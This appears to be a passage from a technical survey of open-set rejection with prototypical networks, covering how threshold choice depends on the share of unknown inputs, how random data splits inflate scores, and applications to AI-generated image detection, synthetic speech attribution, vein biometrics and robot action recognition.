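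Making the known classes easier to separate can make rejection worse. Sharma and colleagues trained their traffic encoder in five ways and found that embeddings that separated the known classes better were worse at rejecting unknown applications, with a correlation of −0.88. Removing every loss designed to shape the distances raised the AUROC of the prototype score from 91.9% to 94.9%. They suggest that spreading the known classes over more of the space leaves less room for unknown inputs. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just five encoders and they also differed in other ways. Still, the result conflicts with the usual argument that margin losses create empty space between classes.

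Training a given network better usually improves both classification and rejection, but accuracy is a poor guide to which loss will give the best rejection. In Genç and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, for example, the prototype loss had the highest accuracy, but the triplet loss, which had the lowest, had the best AUROC on the far sets.

### What balanced tests hide

In most few-shot tests, half the queries are unknown. Suppose the teleconference bot's threshold accepts 90% of known messages and 20% of unknown ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages if 5% or 50% of them are unknown.

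| Outcome | 5% unknown | 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known messages accepted | 855 | 450 |
| Unknown messages accepted | 10 | 100 |
| Unknown share of accepted messages | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| Known messages rejected | 95 | 50 |
| Unknown messages rejected | 40 | 400 |
| Known share of rejected messages | 70% | 11% |

The bot's AUROC is the same in both columns. When 5% of messages are unknown, hardly any of the messages the bot accepts are unknown, but seven in ten of those it rejects are requests it should have accepted.

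The best threshold depends on the mix too. *C2AE* (2019), a method that rejects images it can't reconstruct well, sets its threshold to minimise the total probability of error,

$$(1-p_u)\,P(\text{reject}\mid\text{known})+p_u\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{unknown})$$

where $p_u$ is the share of unknown inputs. Suppose a looser threshold for the bot accepts 98% of known messages and 50% of unknown ones. With 5% unknown traffic, it makes 44 errors per 1,000 messages, compared with 105 for the stricter threshold. With 50% unknown traffic, it makes 260, compared with 150. A threshold tuned on a balanced test would therefore be too strict for a bot that seldom gets irrelevant messages. If booking a wrong appointment is worse than asking the user to rephrase, each term also needs a weight for its cost.

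Many papers never choose a rejection threshold. Berti and colleagues set one at 0.5, which changed the ranking of the methods. On UCF101, STRM made the right accept-or-reject decision for 63.47% of clips with the discriminator and 75.71% with the entropy loss, even though the entropy loss had a lower AUROC. The discriminator ranked the clips better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores.

Researchers disagree about how to test the choice of threshold. *COSTARR* (2025) uses operational open-set accuracy, which is the accuracy on test data at a threshold picked on validation data. It is meant for engineers, who have to choose a threshold before deployment. *SmoothOperator* (2026) avoids this measure because the unknown inputs in validation data often come from another dataset, so the threshold may not suit the real ones. It instead reports the share of known images labelled correctly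 when 5% of unknown images are accepted. But finding that threshold requires the unknown images from the test, which no user has. Users will also face the mismatch between validation and real unknown inputs, so a realistic test should include it.

Drawing known and unknown queries from one dataset causes another problem, because examples from one source share accidental features. On one traffic dataset, Sharma and colleagues' classifier scored 0.992 (F1 averaged over classes) when they split the connections at random, and 0.567 when they kept each recording's connections on the same side of the split. With the random split, the server's address alone was enough to score 0.999. They measured this on known classes, but a random split would also make rejection look easier than it is, because known queries from the same recording as the support examples would lie unusually close to their prototypes.

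The right split depends on how the data were collected. On a second dataset, from a national network, grouping the connections by day made no difference, but testing only on new servers lowered the score from 0.780 to 0.588. Sharma and colleagues recommend training a simple classifier on each identifying detail alone, such as the address, and then choosing a split on which these classifiers fail.

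### Results in use

In *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues built a prototypical network to detect AI-generated images. Real photographs form one class and each image generator forms another. With ten examples per class, the network distinguished real images from those of a generator missing from its training data with an average accuracy of 84.1% across six generators. The best earlier detector reached 72.5%, but it had no examples from the new generator and was trained on only one generator at a time, so the comparison favours the prototypical network. For one generator, ADM, accuracy rose from 62.6% with one example to 79.2% with ten, but only to 81.7% with 200.

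The network has no reject option. When it had no examples from the new generator, it compared each image with the prototypes from training and classified it as fake if the nearest one belonged to any generator, with 77.1% accuracy. An image from the new generator therefore counts as correct if its nearest prototype belongs to any known generator, which is an easier task than recognising that its generator is new.

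*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) tests rejection as part of identifying which system produced a synthetic voice. The network learns prototypes for 44 families of speech generators from hundreds of clips per family, so this is not a few-shot task. The rejection score is the margin between the two best-matching families, which worked much better than the best match alone, as it did for the bronze dwarfs.

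With a threshold chosen on validation data, the system rejected an average of 68.83% of clips from 11 newer generators, but the rate varied widely. It rejected 94.20% of clips from MiniCPM-o-2.6 and only 2.40% from Veena. It attributed 99.70% of Veena's clips to Orpheus, a known system built on the same Llama language model. Negroni and colleagues also found that increasing the number of prototypes per family from three to six raised accuracy on known families from 99.27% to 99.65% but lowered AUROC from 89.84% to 83.76%.

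Biometric identification is a natural use for rejection, since new people enrol all the time and strangers have to be turned away. In *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026) photograph the veins under the skin in near-infrared light. They average a person's enrolment images, seven per finger on the largest dataset, into a prototype and reject anyone whose similarity to every prototype is too low. The equal error rate was 1.57% on the largest finger-vein dataset but 31.54% on a smaller one, which is far too high for access control. Pilarek and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data. The 1.57% may also be slightly optimistic, because the enrolled people were among those used to train the encoder, which wouldn't be true of people who enrol later.

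The skeleton-based recogniser was meant for a robot that hands a person a box when the person reaches for it. In a trial with a live camera, the classifier mistook two other movements for the "get" action, one of them with 99% confidence, and the discriminator rejected both. But the system doesn't track hands or objects, and when "tear up paper" was the only known action, it accepted 42% of clips of people tearing paper and 49% of clips of people stapling a book.
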